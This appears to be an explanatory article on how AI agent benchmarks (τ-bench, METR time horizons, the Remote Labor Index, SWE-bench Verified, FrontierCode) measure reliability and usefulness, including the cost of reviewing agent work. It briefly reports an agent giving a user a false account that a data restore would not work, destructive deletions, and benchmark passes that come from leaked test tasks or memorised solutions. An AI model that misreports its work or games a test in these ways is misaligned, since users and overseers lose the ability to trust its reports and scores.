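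Real steps are rarely independent, so 61% is only a rough guide. Agents sometimes notice and repair their own mistakes, for instance when a test fails. If an agent repairs half of them, its effective reliability per step is 99.5%, and it completes 78% of 50-step tasks. Pan and colleagues point out that coding agents can compile and test their code, whereas a team using an AI agent for insurance work may not learn of a mistake until it causes a financial loss or delays a patient's treatment. The ability to check code this way may be one reason agents spread so quickly in software engineering.

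Failures may also cluster in certain tasks. If an agent never fails on half of a company's tasks and has 98% reliability per step on the other half, its average reliability per step is 99%. It would complete 68% of 50-step tasks, compared with 61% if its reliability were 99% on every task, because its failures are concentrated in the harder half.

Other kinds of dependence make the formula too optimistic. Misreading the task at the start may lead an agent to take many wrong steps. If an agent becomes less reliable as a conversation grows longer, a rate measured on short tasks will overstate its success on long ones.

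The formula also treats all mistakes as equally serious. An agent can still finish a task after a harmless mistake, but a single deletion can destroy completed work.

### τ-bench and consistency in customer support

A support agent has to give the right answer every time a customer brings the same problem. The benchmark *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) measures whether agents do this. A language model plays the customer, and the agent has a written policy and tools for looking up and changing records. The original version had 115 tasks for an online shop and 50 for an airline.

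In one task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and exchange a pet bed and an office chair, but the shop allows either a return or an exchange for each order, not both. The customer prefers whichever saves more money and wants to know both amounts. To pass, the agent must return the bottle, make no other change to the database and mention both $54.04 and $41.64. The grading is quick and objective, but it can miss violations. An agent that returned the bottle without asking for confirmation would break the shop's policy and still pass.

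Yao and colleagues measure consistency with pass^k, the chance that all *k* attempts at a task succeed, averaged over all tasks. If an agent makes *n* attempts at a task and *c* succeed, the estimate for that task is:

C(*c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*)

C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. If an agent succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, there are 70 ways to choose four of the attempts. All four are successes in 15 of those choices, so pass^4 for that task is 15/70 ≈ 21%.

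An agent with an 80% chance of success on every task has a pass^4 of 0.8^4 ≈ 41%. If four customers bring it the same problem, it has a 59% chance of failing at least one of them. But another agent might always solve 80% of the tasks and never solve the other 20%. Its average score and its pass^4 would both be 80%. This second agent is much more useful if a company can identify the tasks it fails and send them to support workers.

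Real agents fall between these extremes. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o passed about 61% of the shop tasks on a single attempt and about 25% on all of eight attempts (pass^8). If all tasks had been equally hard for it, pass^8 would have been about 2%.

By 2026, the best models regularly passed more than 80% of the older tasks, according to *τ-knowledge* by Sierra, the company behind τ-bench. Sierra therefore released a harder set of banking tasks, in which the agent has to find the rules in 698 documents. An average task needs information from about 19 of them. In March 2026, the best model passed 25.5% of these tasks on one attempt and had a pass^4 of 9.3%. GPT-5.5 later reached 37.4% and 20.6%. Qwen3.8 Max, which leads the current ranking in Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, passes 51.3% on one attempt. The two organizations test models differently, so part of the rise since GPT-5.5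 may be due to the method.

The older scores need some caution because about 10% of the shop and airline tasks were invalid, according to *J-tau* (Yano, Hirako and colleagues, 2026). In some, the customer has several payment cards and the instructions don't specify which to use, so the agent can pass only by luck. The scoring also left out attempts in which the model repeatedly gave an empty reply. Counting these as failures cut one small model's airline score from 93.3% to 28.7%, but made little difference to the strongest models. In the paper's corrected Japanese version, Claude Fable 5 passed 91% of airline tasks, 85% of shop tasks and 99% of phone support tasks.

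Researchers can also give an agent the answers by accident. In December 2025, Princeton HAL removed one agent's results from its *TAU-bench Airline* ranking because the agent's file of worked examples contained tasks from the test.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) recommends τ-bench for studying consistency because errors can build up over its long conversations. The benchmark is much less useful for estimating productivity, because its simulated customers don't cancel subscriptions or rate the service, and its score doesn't include the time support workers spend on chats after the agent has failed. At Taobao, customers gave low ratings even to chats that the agent finished alone.

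### METR's time horizon

METR measures agents by the length of the tasks they can complete. It estimates how long each task takes a human expert, then fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from that time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50% chance of success. A three-hour horizon means that the agent succeeds at about half of the tasks that take an expert three hours. It doesn't mean that the agent works for three hours or that it is reliable on such tasks.

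According to the newsletter Understanding AI, OpenAI's o1, released in December 2024, had a horizon of 40 minutes. GPT-5 reached 3 hours in August 2025, and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026. These estimates are very uncertain. METR put Claude Opus 4.5, from late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours.

In January, METR (2026) found that even its updated task set had relatively few tasks that the newest models couldn't complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that time-horizon estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks.

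Most of the tasks involve software or research, and the results don't carry over to all kinds of work. In another January note, METR (2026) reported that horizons for mathematics were similar to those for software, but horizons for using a computer through its screen were 40 to 100 times shorter. A horizon that much shorter than GPT-5's three hours would be about two to five minutes. GPT-5's horizon for software is therefore compatible with ChatGPT Agent getting stuck on a drop-down menu in the same year.

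An agent with a longer horizon also doesn't necessarily save more time. An agent that completes half of all three-hour tasks saves little time if someone needs two hours to find out which ones it completed.

### The Remote Labor Index

Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* tests whether AI agents can complete freelance work. It describes 240 projects that professionals had already completed, such as floor plans, animations, data analysis and web apps. The median project took a person 11.5 hours and cost $200, while the average cost was about $633. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it.

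When the index launched in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the 240 projects. Many results looked amateurish, and others were incomplete or had corrupt files. By mid-2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

The models improved, but the newer agents also worked under better conditions. The first agents had a budget of up to $30 per project, while Fable 5 had $150. The newer agents also had a second agent that criticized their work until it approved the result or the budget ran out. The scores therefore measure what agents can do with this support and don't isolate the gain from the models alone.

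The index comes closer to measuring output than most benchmarks because it uses work that clients paid for. A low success rate can wipe out the savings from using an agent. If a client tried Fable 5 on every project and each attempt used the full $150, the client would spend about $950 per accepted project (150/0.158), more than the average price of hiring a professional. Each attempt would have to cost no more than about $100 to match that price, before counting the time needed to judge the results. Many attempts probably cost less than $150, so the actual cost per accepted project may be lower.

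The index can also understate how useful agents are, because it counts a rejected floor plan as a complete failure even if an architect could correct it in an hour.

### Whether a maintainer would merge the code

SWE-bench Verified, long the best-known test of coding agents, contains 500 real problems from open-source Python projects. An agent solves a problem if its code passes the project's tests. Claude Fable 5 had reached 95.0% by June 2026, according to Digital Applied (2026).

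By then the score meant little. In February, OpenAI had warned that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it examined rejected correct solutions (Epoch AI, *SWE-bench Verified*, 2026). A near-perfect score on such a benchmark is suspicious, because a model that reproduces the original solution from its training data can pass where an equally good new solution would fail.

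Code that passes valid tests may still not be ready to merge. It may be hard to read, or it may change parts of the program that should have stayed the same. Maintainers also turn down working code because they prefer a different solution, as the rejected pull requests in open-source projects showed.

In October 2026 Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, launched FrontierCode 2.0. It has 132 tasks in real open-source projects, according to Artificial Analysis, and grades each change on whether a maintainer would merge it. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An older model scored 95.0% on SWE-bench Verified. Because both the models and the tasks differ, FrontierCode's stricter grading may not explain the whole gap.

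FrontierCode measures something closer to useful output than SWE-bench Verified does, but like a merge rate, its score leaves out the maintainer's time.

### Why higher scores may not raise output

Benchmark tasks are tidier than most jobs. The agent starts with a written description and everything it needs, and its work ends once it has been graded. At work, someone first has to find out what the customer wants, and may then have to wait for a colleague's approval. The Remote Labor Index, for example, leaves out projects that require talking to clients.

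METR notes that in SWE-Lancer, an OpenAI benchmark of paid programming jobs, the price of a job didn't correlate with a model's success rate. So an agent that passes more tasks isn't necessarily able to do more difficult or valuable work.

Automatic grading can make agents look better than they are. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and adjusted it until its overall result for four older models matched that of human evaluators. It then greatly overestimated two newer models:

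| Model | Accepted by humans | Accepted by the AI judge |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% | 17.9% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% | 18.8% |

In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and produce a realistic picture of it. The picture looked good, but it came from an image generator, and the 3D model was crude and unfinished. A judge has to open the 3D file to notice this, and current agents are poor at using 3D software. A person who looks only at the picture could also miss the problem, much as readers can overlook false references in a report.

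Most benchmarks also don't measure the time spent on review. Suppose a developer has 20 tasks that would each take an hour by hand. An agent attempts all of them, and the developer checks every result and redoes the failures. The table shows how long this takes in total, compared with 20 hours without the agent.

| Time to check each result | Agent succeeds on 80% | Agent succeeds on 95% |
|---|---|---|
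| 45 minutes | 19 hours | 16 hours |
| 20 minutes | 10 hours 40 minutes | 7 hours 40 minutes |

When checks are slow, raising the success rate from 80% to 95% saves 3 hours. Making the checks faster saves more than 8 hours at either success rate but wouldn't change a benchmark score.

The developer would save the most time by not checking anything, but at a 95% success rate, one of the 20 changes would go live with a fault. If the fault is a misplaced button, the developer can fix it once someone complains. If it deletes customer data, recovery depends on whether a backup exists and whether anyone thinks to try it. Lemkin got his data back because he tried the restore function even though the agent had told him it wouldn't work.
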